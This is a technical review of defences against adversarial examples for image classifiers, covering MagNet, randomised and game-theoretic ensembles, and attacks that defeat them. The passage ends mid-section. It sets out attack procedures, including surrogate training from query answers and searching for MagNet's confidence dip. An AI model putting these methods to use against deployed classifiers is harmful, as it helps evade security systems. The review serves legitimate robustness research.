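MagNet's perfect score against the fast gradient sign method is higher than its accuracy on untouched images. The classifier mislabels 9.4% of natural CIFAR-10 images, so even a perfect reformer would leave about that many errors, unless Meng and Chen attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The detectors probably rejected most of the attacked images, so a user would have received very few labels.

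The results for the two iterated $L_2$ attacks are consistent with the proposed division of labour, in which the detectors handle large changes and the reformer repairs small ones. The attack with the larger distortion did more damage to the undefended classifier, but MagNet defended against it better. The results also suggest that the reformer was the weaker component on CIFAR-10.

The $L_0$ attack, which changes as few pixels as possible, was the most successful on MNIST and the second most successful on CIFAR-10. MagNet was therefore somewhat weak against changes concentrated in a few pixels, even in its original tests.

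### The confidence experiment

The best evidence for the division of labour between MagNet's detectors and its reformer comes from a test in which Meng and Chen varied the confidence $\kappa$ of the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack, which also changed the size of the distortion. $\kappa$ ranged from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10, while MagNet stayed the same. Without MagNet, nearly every attack succeeded.

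On CIFAR-10, the reformer did best at low confidence $\kappa$. As $\kappa$ rose, it repaired fewer images, but the detectors rejected more. The combined accuracy dipped in the middle of the range, where the reformer had begun to fail and the detectors were not yet fully effective, but it stayed above 80% at every level. On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 99%, and Meng and Chen thought the classifier and MagNet were strong enough there to prevent a dip.

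A hypothetical example shows why the middle of the range is the most informative. Suppose the reformer would repair a share $R$ of the attacked images and the detectors would reject a share $D$. If the two fail independently, the system handles $1-(1-R)(1-D)$ of the images. If the weaker component handles only images that the stronger one also handles, the system does no better than the stronger one alone.

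| Confidence | Reformer alone | Detectors alone | Together, if independent | Together, if they overlap completely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 95.25% | 95% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| High | 5% | 95% | 95.25% | 95% |

At either end of the table, one component accounts for nearly all of the combined score, so the score is almost no help in judging whether the two fail on the same images. In the middle, the two cases differ by 25 points. The table also shows that the combined score can dip even if the components fail independently, because two half-effective defences will still both miss some images.

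The experiment supports the second premise of the argument for combining defences. A reformer alone would have failed at high confidence and a detector alone at low confidence, while the pair worked fairly well at both. But the attacker chooses $\kappa$, so the lowest point of the curve matters more than the average. Meng and Chen report 93.7% for this attack in their main results without giving the confidence level, and the attack did noticeably better at its best setting. If the attacker can submit several versions of each image, each with a different $\kappa$, at least one version can pass for a much larger share of images than would pass at any single level.

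The experiment also varied only the confidence of one attack. In that attack, distortion rises with confidence, which is why one component could compensate as the other weakened. Other attacks might raise confidence without making the image look less natural to the detectors. Meng and Chen acknowledge that MagNet may have done well only because the attacks weren't powerful enough.

### The elastic-net attack

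Within a year, Lu and colleagues found a better attack that used no information about MagNet. They ran the elastic-net attack, which penalises $L_1$ distortion, against the undefended classifier and passed the resulting images to MagNet. Carlini and Wagner had already beaten MagNet by training copies of its autoencoders, but that attack required knowing its design.

They trained their own MagNet with the published settings and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. They tried four values of the $L_1$ penalty $\beta$ and varied $\kappa$ in steps of 5 over the same ranges as Meng and Chen. An attack succeeded if MagNet accepted the image and mislabelled it.

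| | Carlini-Wagner | Elastic-net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best success rate on MNIST | 10% | 90.2% |
| Average $L_2$ distortion of the successful images | 1.48 | 2.80 |
| Best success rate on CIFAR-10 | 52% | 79.8% |
| Average $L_2$ distortion of the successful images | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The Carlini-Wagner column shows the attack from the confidence experiment. Its success rate of 52% means that MagNet handled only 48% of the images at $\kappa = 20$, whereas Meng and Chen had reported more than 80% at every confidence level. The dip also appeared on MNIST, at confidences between 10 and 20. Lu and colleagues say they could not reproduce the original results, even though Meng helped them understand the training procedure. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was less accurate, at 86.9% instead of 90.6%, which may explain part of the difference. The depth of the dip evidently depends on details of training,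 so the design does not reliably achieve 80%.

The successful elastic-net images had larger $L_2$ distortions, so the comparison isn't between attacks of equal size. Size alone does not explain the result, though. A Carlini-Wagner attack at higher confidence also makes larger changes, and on MNIST no confidence up to 40 got more than 10% of the images through. (Lu and colleagues also report $L_1$ distortions, but some of the MNIST values are smaller than the $L_2$ distortions for the same images, which is mathematically impossible.)

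They then tried to strengthen MagNet on MNIST by adding the two divergence detectors, by increasing the filters per layer from 3 to 256, and by doing both.

| MNIST version | Accuracy on natural images | Best elastic-net success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 99.1% | 90.2% |
| With two divergence detectors | 97.8% | 55.6% |
| With 256 filters | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| With both | 97.6% | 66.3% |

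The extra detectors helped, but more than half of the adversarial images still got through, and MagNet mishandled over twice as many natural images as before. The larger autoencoders improved the defence against the Carlini-Wagner attack but weakened it against the elastic-net attack, whose success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.8% to 93.7%. Training the autoencoders to minimise absolute error instead of squared error didn't solve the problem either.

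### Why one kind of image can beat every component

Lu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to its focus on the pixels that matter most to the classifier. The structure of MagNet suggests why this would defeat detectors and reformer together. They all depend on autoencoders trained on the same natural images. Suppose that these autoencoders reproduce an attacked image almost exactly, so that $ae(x') \approx x'$. Then

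- the reconstruction error is small, so the reconstruction-error detectors accept the image;
- the classifier gives nearly the same output for the image and its reconstruction, so the divergence detectors accept it too;
- the reformer returns nearly the same image, so the classifier still gives the wrong label.

MagNet's combination of detectors and a reformer assumes that an adversarial image is either unusual enough for a detector to flag or close enough to a natural image for the reformer to correct. If the autoencoders copy an adversarial image faithfully, the detectors miss it and the reformer does not correct it.

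A faint haze over the whole picture is unlikely to get past MagNet's detector. An autoencoder trained on clean digits is unlikely to copy the haze, so it would add up to a large $L_1$ reconstruction error. With $\beta = 0.1$, the elastic-net attack removes any haze of up to 0.1 per pixel, leaving fewer, stronger changes. Some of these may look enough like pieces of a pen stroke for the autoencoder to keep them.

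The results with 256 filters are consistent with this explanation. A more accurate autoencoder makes smaller errors on natural images, which allows a lower threshold and makes faint noise easier to detect, but it may also reproduce the strong changes more accurately. The explanation can't be complete, though, because the divergence detectors did stop many of the images. Redrawing those images must have changed the classifier's output noticeably, even where the label stayed wrong.

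The attack may not be fully oblivious, because Lu and colleagues report the best of many settings. An attacker who had never heard of MagNet would have no reason to choose $\kappa = 15$. They could find it by trial and error if they could submit images and see the answers, but Meng and Chen's tests allowed no such feedback.

### Training a surrogate from the defence's answers

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine later defences against attackers who could use feedback. Their attackers knew the parameters of neither the classifier nor the defence, which is the usual sense of "black-box" and not Meng and Chen's. One attacker trained a surrogate classifier on the original training images and their true labels. The other, which they call adaptive, trained the surrogate on the defended system's own answers:

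1. Start with some or all of the original training images and discard their labels.
2. Send each image to the defended system and record the class it returns. Throw away any image that it rejects.
3. Train the surrogate on these answers.
4. Use the surrogate's gradients to make an altered copy of each image, which doubles the collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for four rounds of training in all.
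6. Run ordinary gradient attacks on the surrogate and submit the results to the defended system.

The system returns only a class, without probabilities. The procedure starts from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and doubles the collection three times before the last round of training, so it needs up to 400,000 queries.

Three of the nine defences combine several classifiers. Two are Ensemble Diversity and Error Correcting Codes, which Tramèr and colleagues had broken with full access. The third is Buffer Zones, or BUZz, in which each classifier applies its own secret transformation to the image and the system rejects the image unless all the classifiers agree. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack that worked best on the undefended classifier, a version of the iterated gradient-sign method that carries momentum from one step to the next. The $L_\infty$ limit was 0.05,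 and rejecting an attacked image counts as a success for the defence.

| Defence | Natural images | Attacked, surrogate trained on true labels | Attacked, surrogate trained on the system's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.8% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 94.3% | 38.5% | 14.7% |
| Error Correcting Codes | 89.1% | 38.1% | 22.9% |
| Four random image transformations | 75.1% | 44.5% | 44.3% |
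| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% | 61.7% | 57.8% |
| BUZz-2 | 85.1% | 69.9% | 75.2% |
| BUZz-8, a larger version | 75.7% | 89.2% | 92.6% |

Ensemble Diversity and Error Correcting Codes did no better than a single undefended classifier against either attacker, and both did worse than it against the attacker who sent queries. Mahmood and colleagues chose Ensemble Diversity partly because its training makes the classifiers differ, which might have stopped adversarial examples from transferring. They have no explanation for why it did worse than no defence.

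Of the nine defences, only BUZz and The Odds are Odd improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 25 points or more. Both can reject images, and both lose considerable accuracy on natural images. Some of their gain comes from rejecting images. If The Odds are Odd lost its 21 points on natural images by rejecting inputs at random, the same rate of rejection would have raised its score on attacked images by about 17 points, roughly half of its actual gain of 32. The same calculation accounts for only about 14 of the 67 points that BUZz-8 gained. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, BUZz-8 gained 81 points under the same attack and The Odds are Odd gained 2.

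BUZz is therefore the strongest case in the study for combining defences, but the attack on it was weaker than it could have been. Both versions scored higher against the attacker who could send queries than against the one who could not, even though more access can't make an attacker weaker. The likely cause is step 2, which left the surrogate with fewer images to learn from. For BUZz-8, 89.2% is the better estimate, but it is still only an upper bound. Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether a surrogate that learned to predict rejections would do better.

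They also argue that a defence may withstand white-box attacks but still fail against black-box ones, because an attacker can use a surrogate model's gradients when the defence has obfuscated its own. A real attacker with full access could also train a surrogate.

### What the attacker's budget buys

The 2021 version of Mahmood and colleagues' paper separately measures how much querying the system helps an attacker on Fashion-MNIST. With the same training images, surrogate design and attack method, training the surrogate on the system's answers raised the attack's success rate by at least 20 percentage points against seven of the nine defences, and by 24 points against the undefended classifier. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having more images to train the surrogate on, and less from learning how a particular defence behaves.

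The amount of data the attacker has matters just as much. On CIFAR-10, the same undefended classifier was 79.3% accurate under black-box attack when the querying attacker started with 1% of the training images, 42.6% when they started with half, and 25.9% when they started with all of them. A claim of black-box security is therefore almost impossible to interpret unless it states how much data and how many queries the attacker had. *PubDef* (2023) similarly distinguishes attackers who can only transfer examples from surrogate or public models from those who can query the target, as anyone can when a company offers a classifier through a cloud service.

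An attacker may not need a surrogate. The survey *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that search for adversarial examples by querying the target directly. Some use the probabilities it returns, and others use only the label. SurFree, a label-only attack, can build an adversarial example against an undefended classifier in 500 queries or fewer. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues left such attacks out of their study because even a little random noise in the defence can disrupt them, but the standard MagNet adds no noise when in use.

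An attacker can also use one surrogate to attack a whole family of defences. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports an attack on diffusion purifiers that uses a single surrogate purifier and averages gradients over its random noise. Each purifier in the study was effective against an ordinary gradient attack, but images built on the surrogate transferred across them. This simple attack transferred better than several designed for diffusion purifiers. The attacker has to know that the target uses a purifier, but not which one.

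An attacker could use MagNet's answers to find the dip. A rejection suggests that the confidence is too high, and a correct label suggests that it is too low. Trying every level from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 takes 21 queries per image. On Lu and colleagues' version of MagNet, this search would get the plain Carlini-Wagner attack past the defence for at least 52% of CIFAR-10 images, since that many already pass at $\kappa = 20$. The attacker would not have to know that MagNet contains an autoencoder.

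## Choosing a defence at random and keeping the choice secret

The Carlini-Wagner attack always beats MagNet's reformer when the attacker knows its parameters, and Meng and Chen see no way to prevent this. They regard a defended classifier as another imperfect classifier, with adversarial examples of its own. To defend against a grey-box attacker, who knows the design but not the parameters, they propose training several autoencoders and picking one at random at run time, either once per session or for each image.

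### Eight autoencoders trained to differ

Picking at random is pointless if the autoencoders are all alike. Meng and Chen therefore train $n$ of them together and subtract a term that grows as their outputs spread apart:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{MSE}\big(x, ae_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{MSE}\Big(ae_i(x), \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} ae_j(x)\Big)$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum is the usual reconstruction error, and the second measures how far each output lies from the average output.

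A little algebra shows how strong the push is. Let $e_i = ae_i(x) - x$ be the error of autoencoder $i$ and $\bar{e}$ the average of these errors. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|e_i - \bar{e}\|_2^2 + n\|\bar{e}\|_2^2$$

The first part covers errors that differ from one autoencoder to the next, and the second covers errors they share. Meng and Chen used $\alpha = 0.2$, which gives differing errors 80% of their usual weight and shared errors their full weight. If two autoencoders get a pixel wrong by 0.1 in the same direction, the loss is 0.020. If they get it wrong in opposite directions, the loss is 0.016. If both get the pixel right, the loss is zero, even though they agree. The penalty on resemblance is therefore mild. It also applies only to natural training images and does not directly measure whether an attack on one autoencoder works on another.

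### The comparison with cryptographic keys

Meng and Chen took the idea from cryptography. A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because an attacker without the secret key can do no better than try keys one by one. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, while a pool of eight autoencoders has only eight, the same as a three-bit key.

A defender could train more autoencoders, and could also point out that a grey-box attacker doesn't know the parameters of any of them. Training starts from random values, so the number of possible pools is enormous. The analogy with a cryptographic key has a worse problem, though. Decrypting a message with a key that is wrong by a single bit gives gibberish, whereas an adversarial example built on the wrong autoencoder may still work on the right one. The attacker doesn't need to know which autoencoder the defender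 picked if one image fools most of the pool, and doesn't need access to the pool if autoencoders trained in the same way have similar weaknesses.

Meng and Chen say they assume that attacks seldom transfer between autoencoders and that an attacker cannot feasibly mislead all of them. They leave a theoretical analysis to others.

### The grey-box test

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders of the same design, trained separately for three passes through the data and then together, with the loss above, for ten more. The published Carlini-Wagner attack handles only one network, so they removed MagNet's detectors and attacked the classifier with a single reformer in front of it. They set the attack's confidence to 0, because MagNet relies on its detectors to stop high-confidence attacks.

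| Reformer in use | Accuracy on attacked images |
| --- | --- |
| The one the attacker had aimed at | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| One of the other seven | 90.5% to 94.1% |
| One of the eight, drawn at random | 80.3% to 81.7% |

The last row follows from the other two. The defender draws the attacked reformer one time in eight, and the others average about 92.5%, so

$$\frac{1}{8} \times 0\% + \frac{7}{8} \times 92.5\% \approx 81\%$$

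The figure is for an attacker who targets only one member of the pool. By the same arithmetic, a pool of 100 would score 91.6%. The attacker had that member's real parameters, which a grey-box attacker should not have, but did not try to fool the other seven. The attack also used confidence 0, the setting at which attacks transfer worst.

Even this attacker can improve the odds by trying again. Suppose MagNet picks a new reformer at random for every submission, and an altered image fools only one of the eight. An attacker who submits that image ten times gets it past the defence at least once with probability $1 - (7/8)^{10}$, or about 74%. If MagNet instead keeps the same reformer for a whole session, an attacker with access to the pool can prepare one image for each reformer and needs at most eight submissions.

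Srisakaokul, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MULDEF*, applied similar reasoning to whole classifiers. They trained up to five, each partly on adversarial examples made to fool the earlier ones. They argue that if an attacker targets one of $N$ models, a randomly drawn model has an $(N-1)/N$ chance of not being fooled. They report that accuracy on attacked images rose by 22–74% in a white-box setting. However, a white-box attacker has access to all $N$ models and has no reason to attack just one.

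### Thirty-two private copies

Carlini and Wagner replied to MagNet in November 2017. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for images that would get past all of them. The defender used 16 others, which the attack never saw. Let $g_j(x')$ be the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target label $t$, after the attacker's reformer $j$ has redrawn the image. With $D_j$ for the scores of the attacker's detectors and $\tau_j$ for their thresholds, the attack minimises

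$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \max\big(-\kappa,\, g_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(0,\, D_j(x') - \tau_j\big)$$

The first sum falls as the classifier assigns the target label $t$ to the outputs of more reformers. The second reaches zero when no detector raises an alarm. Each extra network only adds a term to the loss, which deals with the difficulty that had led Meng and Chen to remove the detectors.

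To give the images some margin for transfer, Carlini and Wagner set the confidence $\kappa$ to 1 instead of 0 and made their own detectors stricter than the defender's. Each of their detectors rejected 1% of natural images, compared with 0.1% for the defender's. They did not tune these settings and expect tuning would have reduced the distortion.

| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Average $L_2$ distortion, undefended | Average $L_2$ distortion, with MagNet |
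| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

These were targeted attacks with randomly chosen target labels, which are harder than the untargeted attacks in the MagNet paper. MagNet raised the distortion needed by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. The attack paper's conclusion gives an increase of about 30% for all three defences it covers, including APE-GAN, but that is too low for MagNet. A distortion of 0.45 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.8% of its range.

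The attack does not identify which autoencoder the defender drew, or even which 16 were in the pool. Carlini and Wagner do not mention the penalty on resemblance, so a pool trained with it might have been slightly harder to attack. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the difference is unlikely to be large.

### Adding more random choices

Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, noticed that Meng and Chen had not tested an attack that averages its gradients over all eight autoencoders. They guessed that averaging over so few choices would add only "a trivial amount of computation". Their answer was to make the number of choices grow exponentially. They put one autoencoder in front of the classifier and one after each of its convolutional layers, and switched each on or off at random. A network with seven such layers then has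 $2^{1+7} = 256$ arrangements for the price of eight autoencoders. (The paper prints the result as 64.)

They tested a smaller network on MNIST. It had three places where an autoencoder could go, which gave eight possible arrangements. The table shows how often the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded.

| Defence | Images built on the undefended network | Images built on the defended network |
| --- | --- | --- |
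| None | 99.0% | – |
| All three autoencoders always on | 1.4% | 97.7% |
| Random arrangement | 14.0% | 98.4% |

Once the attack took the defence into account, the random version did no better than the fixed one. Adam and colleagues attribute this to the network's small size. The attack takes many steps, each against a new random arrangement, so it had run against all eight arrangements by the time it finished. They believe a network of 25 or more layers would make the attack computationally infeasible.

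Having many possible arrangements seems unlikely to stop an attacker. With 26 places there would be about 67 million arrangements, but an attacker only has to estimate the average gradient. The error of an estimate from $m$ random draws shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ and depends on how much the gradients vary, not on how many arrangements exist. Athalye and colleagues had already beaten random resizing and padding this way.

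Adam and colleagues found that, across arrangements, the rate at which attacks transferred between networks closely followed the cosine similarity of the networks' gradients, which measures how nearly the gradients point the same way. They then trained eight pairs of networks to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. The median share of attacks that transferred was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. A defender who wants diversity should therefore measure it using gradients, whereas MagNet's penalty is based on outputs.

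Low transfer does not make a random choice safe, however. If two classifiers' gradients are perpendicular, a small step against one does nothing to the other, so the attacker can alternate between them and fool both, though this takes more distortion. If the class boundaries are flat, at right angles to each other and each at distance $r$ from the image, crossing $N$ of them takes a change of length $r\sqrt{N}$. For 16 classifiers, that is four times the distortion needed for one. MagNet's 16 autoencoders increased the distortion by a factor of at most 1.5, so in practice they were far from independent.

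### A game with two defences and two attacks

Random choice can still help, and game theory shows when. The defender chooses probabilities for the defences, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender's payoff is the robust accuracy. The attacker may know the probabilities but not which defence is drawn.

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured many such payoffs on CIFAR-10. Two of their defences are a ResNet (a standard convolutional network) and a vision transformer, both adversarially trained. The table gives the accuracy of each under attacks built on either model.

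| Attack built on | ResNet | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 45% | 84% |
| Vision transformer | 76% | 28.5% |

A defender who always uses the ResNet is guaranteed 45% accuracy, and one who always uses the transformer is guaranteed 28.5%. Suppose the defender uses the ResNet with probability $p$. The first attack then leaves an accuracy of $45p + 84(1-p)$, and the second leaves $76p + 28.5(1-p)$. The defender's guarantee is the smaller of the two, and it is highest where they are equal, at $p = 0.64$. Both attacks then leave 59%, which is 14 points more than the ResNet alone guarantees.

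Choosing at random between two defences beats always using the better one if and only if the attack that hurts the better one most does less damage to the other. The attack that hurts the ResNet most leaves the transformer 84% accurate, so sometimes choosing the transformer makes that attack less effective.

Rathbun and colleagues also ran an attack on both networks at once, which the table leaves out. It left the ResNet 52% accurate and the transformer 40.5% accurate. It is weaker against each network than the attack built for that network, but it cuts the mixture's accuracy from 59% to 48%. The defender's best response is to use the ResNet 86% of the time, which guarantees about 50%. The joint attack therefore reduces the advantage of mixing from 14 percentage points to 5. A joint attack that left both networks at 45% or below would have eliminated the advantage.

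### Moving-target defence

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, applied this kind of game to neural networks in the same month that the MagNet paper first appeared. They took the name "moving-target defence" from software security, where it means constantly switching between systems. In their game, known as a Stackelberg game, the defender first commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker, who can learn them by watching the system, responds with the best attack on the list. Legitimate users are also players, so the solution weighs accuracy on natural images against accuracy under attack according to how common attacks are.

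They trained three very different networks on MNIST (a convolutional, a plain fully connected and a recurrent one) and built a fast-gradient-sign attack on each, with $\epsilon = 0.3$. When every input is an attack, the results are as follows.

| Defender's policy | Images misclassified under the best attack |
| --- | --- |
| Always the fully connected network | 98% |
| Always the convolutional network | 88.4% |
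| Each network a third of the time | 76% |
| Best mixture | 70% |

The best mixture uses the recurrent network about two-thirds of the time and the convolutional one for most of the rest. All three attacks do equally well against it. On ImageNet, the attacks were universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image. A mixture drawn from six networks was 42% accurate under these attacks, compared with 22% for the best single network.

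Sengupta and colleagues also proposed a measure of how much a collection has to gain from switching. Let $h_u$ be the percentage of images on which attack $u$ fools the network it hurts most, and $l_u$ the percentage for the network it hurts least. The collection's differential immunity is then

$$\delta = \min_u \left(1 - \frac{l_u}{h_u + 1}\right)$$

The score is near 1 if every attack is highly effective against one network and has no effect on another, and near 0 if some attack is equally effective against all of them. The MNIST networks scored 0.29 and the ImageNet networks 0.34, although their designs differed considerably.

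Choosing at random can also do worse than always using one network. Sengupta and colleagues adversarially trained the three MNIST networks and attacked them again, adding a Carlini-Wagner attack to the list. In a test on only 20 images, that attack fooled the networks 20%, 10% and 40% of the time, so choosing each with equal probability gives an average of 23%. No attack on the list fooled the first, the convolutional network, more than 20% of the time. The best mixture is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best single network only against the listed attacks, and the paper built each fast-gradient-sign attack and each universal perturbation on one network alone.

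### Mixed experts

Rathbun and colleagues added attacks on pairs of defences. Their main CIFAR-10 game has seven defences: two versions of a defence that applies random image transformations, the two adversarially trained networks above, two spiking networks (which pass signals as discrete pulses), and a defence that attacks the input using one network before classifying it with another. The attacker knows every parameter of all seven, but not the outcome of the random draw. Rathbun and colleagues measured the payoffs on 800 images per attack, found the best probabilities by linear programming, and tested them on 200 more images.

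| Policy on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Best single defence | 45% |
| One of the seven, with equal probability | 51.6% |
| One of the seven, with the best probabilities | 56.4% |
| A vote by a group drawn at random | 62.9% |
| The same, but a group without a clear winner rejects the image | 82.3% |

Only the last row allows rejection, and it counts each rejected attack as a success. Its accuracy on natural images is about 83%, compared with 82% for the best single defence, 86% for a single draw with the best probabilities and 94% for the vote. The random choice itself accounts for the difference between 45% and 56.4%.

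The best probabilities assign 27% of the draws to one of the spiking networks, even though an attack built on it reduces its accuracy to 0%. That attack barely affects the adversarially trained networks, which stay 86% and 95.5% accurate. A defence that fails on its own can therefore improve a mixture, because an attacker who targets it does less damage to the other defences.

The 56.4% holds only for the attacks in the table. Adding an attack can lower the value of the game but never raise it, and no attack in the table targets more than two of the seven defences. Rathbun and colleagues stopped at two because of the computation required and because their joint attack "does not scale well" beyond that. Against three undefended networks at once, it left them 63%, 32% and 46% accurate. Undefended networks are normally easy to fool, so the attack was probably missing many images that would have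 fooled all three. It is not known whether an attack on the whole mixture would lower the 56.4% to 45% or below.

### Why a mixture should beat any single classifier

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued for mixing without relying on a list of attacks. Their attacker may change every image by up to a fixed distance, but incurs a small penalty $\lambda$ for each image altered (or, in another version, for the average size of the changes). They prove two results for classifiers with two classes.

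There is no pure equilibrium, which would be a classifier and an attack that are each the best reply to the other. The best attack pushes images near the class boundary just across it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip where those images land, which makes a different attack the best one. No fixed classifier is therefore optimal against every attack.

Second, a suitable mixture beats any fixed classifier $h_1$. Let $h_2$ be the best reply to the best attack on $h_1$. The system uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise, where $\alpha$ is larger than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The attack on $h_1$ fails whenever the system draws $h_2$. An altered image that fools only $h_2$ succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$, which is less than the penalty $\lambda$ for altering the image, so a rational attacker does not alter it.

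The theorem gives no minimum size for the improvement, and its proof depends on penalising the attacker for altering an image. The usual tests impose no such penalty.

Pinot and colleagues turned the proof into a training method. They trained $h_1$ by adversarial training, trained $h_2$ on adversarial examples made to fool $h_1$, and chose $h_2$ at random 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 55% accurate under projected gradient descent, against 42% for adversarial training alone. The attacker knew the probabilities and followed the gradient of the average loss, which was then the recommended way to attack a randomised defence.

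In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let the attacker randomise too. They prove that the game then has no duality gap, which means the two players can guarantee themselves the same value, at least approximately. A defender with the best mixture can therefore publish its probabilities without losing anything, as long as the individual draw stays secret.

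### When attacking the average fails

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the recommended attack, which follows the gradient of the average loss, can miss adversarial examples. Suppose a system uses each of two linear classifiers half the time. The attacker can fool the first by moving an image 0.8 to the left and the second by moving it 0.8 downwards, but may move it by only 1 in total. The gradient points diagonally, and a diagonal move of length 1 goes only 0.71 left and 0.71 down. This fools neither classifier, so the system looks 100% accurate. Moving the image straight left would have fooled the first classifier and cut the accuracy to 50%.

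Their own attack, called ARC, avoids this by treating the classifiers one at a time:

1. Start with the classifier that the system uses most often.
2. Estimate the direction and distance to its nearest class boundary.
3. Combine a step in that direction with the change made so far, weighting the new step heavily enough to cross the boundary if it is within reach.
4. Keep the result only if the system's expected accuracy does not rise.
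5. Go on to the next classifier, and repeat the whole cycle many times.

Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the mixtures of Pinot and colleagues and attacked them in both ways. The $L_\infty$ limit was 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Adversarially trained network alone | Mixture, attack on the average loss | Mixture, ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
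| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every row, the mixture was weaker than one of its members. The best policy was to use the adversarially trained network every time.

A simple check would have shown that the 61.1% was too high. That mixture used the adversarially trained network for about 90% of draws. An attacker who ignores the second network leaves the first one 45.7% accurate, so even if the second were never wrong, the mixture's accuracy could be no more than $0.9 \times 45.7\% + 10\% \approx 51\%$. Running the attack on the average loss from ten random starting points didn't lower the measured accuracy, which rose slightly to 63%. The extra runs serve only to find a higher average loss, which need not mean more mistakes.

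The failure matters most for collections trained to be diverse. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained with DVERGE, an earlier method that trains networks to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on attacks built on the others and near 0% on attacks built on itself, much like MagNet's eight autoencoders. If each network were equally likely to be chosen, an attack aimed at only one would reduce accuracy to about 58%. The attack on the average loss reduced it to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%.

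### The exact condition for two classifiers

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each classifier err. Let $q$ be the share for which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no single altered image that fools both. Random choice beats the better classifier if and only if

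$$q > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

When this holds, the best policy is to toss a fair coin, and the attacker succeeds at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - q)$$

When it does not hold, the defender should always use the better classifier. No intermediate probability is ever the unique best choice.

The proof sorts images into five kinds. Suppose the system uses the two classifiers with probabilities $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. If one altered image fools both, the attacker always succeeds. If the attacker can fool only one of them, the success rate is that classifier's probability. If neither can be fooled, the success rate is zero. The remaining case, which makes up the share $q$, is the only one that favours an even split. Here each classifier can be fooled, but not by the same altered image, so the attacker targets the one used more often and succeeds at a rate of $\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$.

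This differs from the earlier two-by-two game, where the best probability was 0.64, because here the attacker can choose a different attack for every image. It also means mixing two classifiers can at best halve the attacker's success rate. If an attacker can fool each classifier on half of all images, a coin toss reduces the success rate to 25%, provided no altered image fools both. If $q$ is only 10%, the rate is 45%.

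The condition explains why the mixtures of Pinot and colleagues failed. Their second classifier had no robustness, so $\eta_2$ was 1. With $\eta_1$ at 0.54, as in the ResNet-20 case, $q$ would have to exceed 46% of all images, and even then the mixture could not score above 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommend using classifiers that are about equally robust, but warn that a large $q$ is very hard to achieve because attacks transfer. The 2026 attack built on a single surrogate purifier showed that diffusion purifiers have the same problem.

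They also propose BARRE, a training method designed to satisfy the condition. They report that its random ensembles are about as robust as adversarially trained networks and as MRBoost, an ensemble that runs every member on every image and needs about four times the computation. A random ensemble runs only one member per image, so it needs less computation than the alternatives but is no more robust.

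## Requiring an attack to defeat every defence at once

When a defender runs every defence on each input, instead of picking one at random, an altered image has to get past all of them. The third premise of the argument for combining defences is that this makes an attack harder. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested that premise on three combinations. Their attacker knew every parameter of the classifier and the defences, and adapted the attack to each combination. They drew 100 test images from a dataset, dropped those that the classifier already mislabelled, and measured how hard the attack was by the average $L_2$ distortion.

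### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi designed feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies. It simplifies the image in two ways:

- Colour-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of $2^b$ evenly spaced values. At 1 bit, every pixel becomes black or white, so a change has no effect unless it carries the pixel past 0.5.
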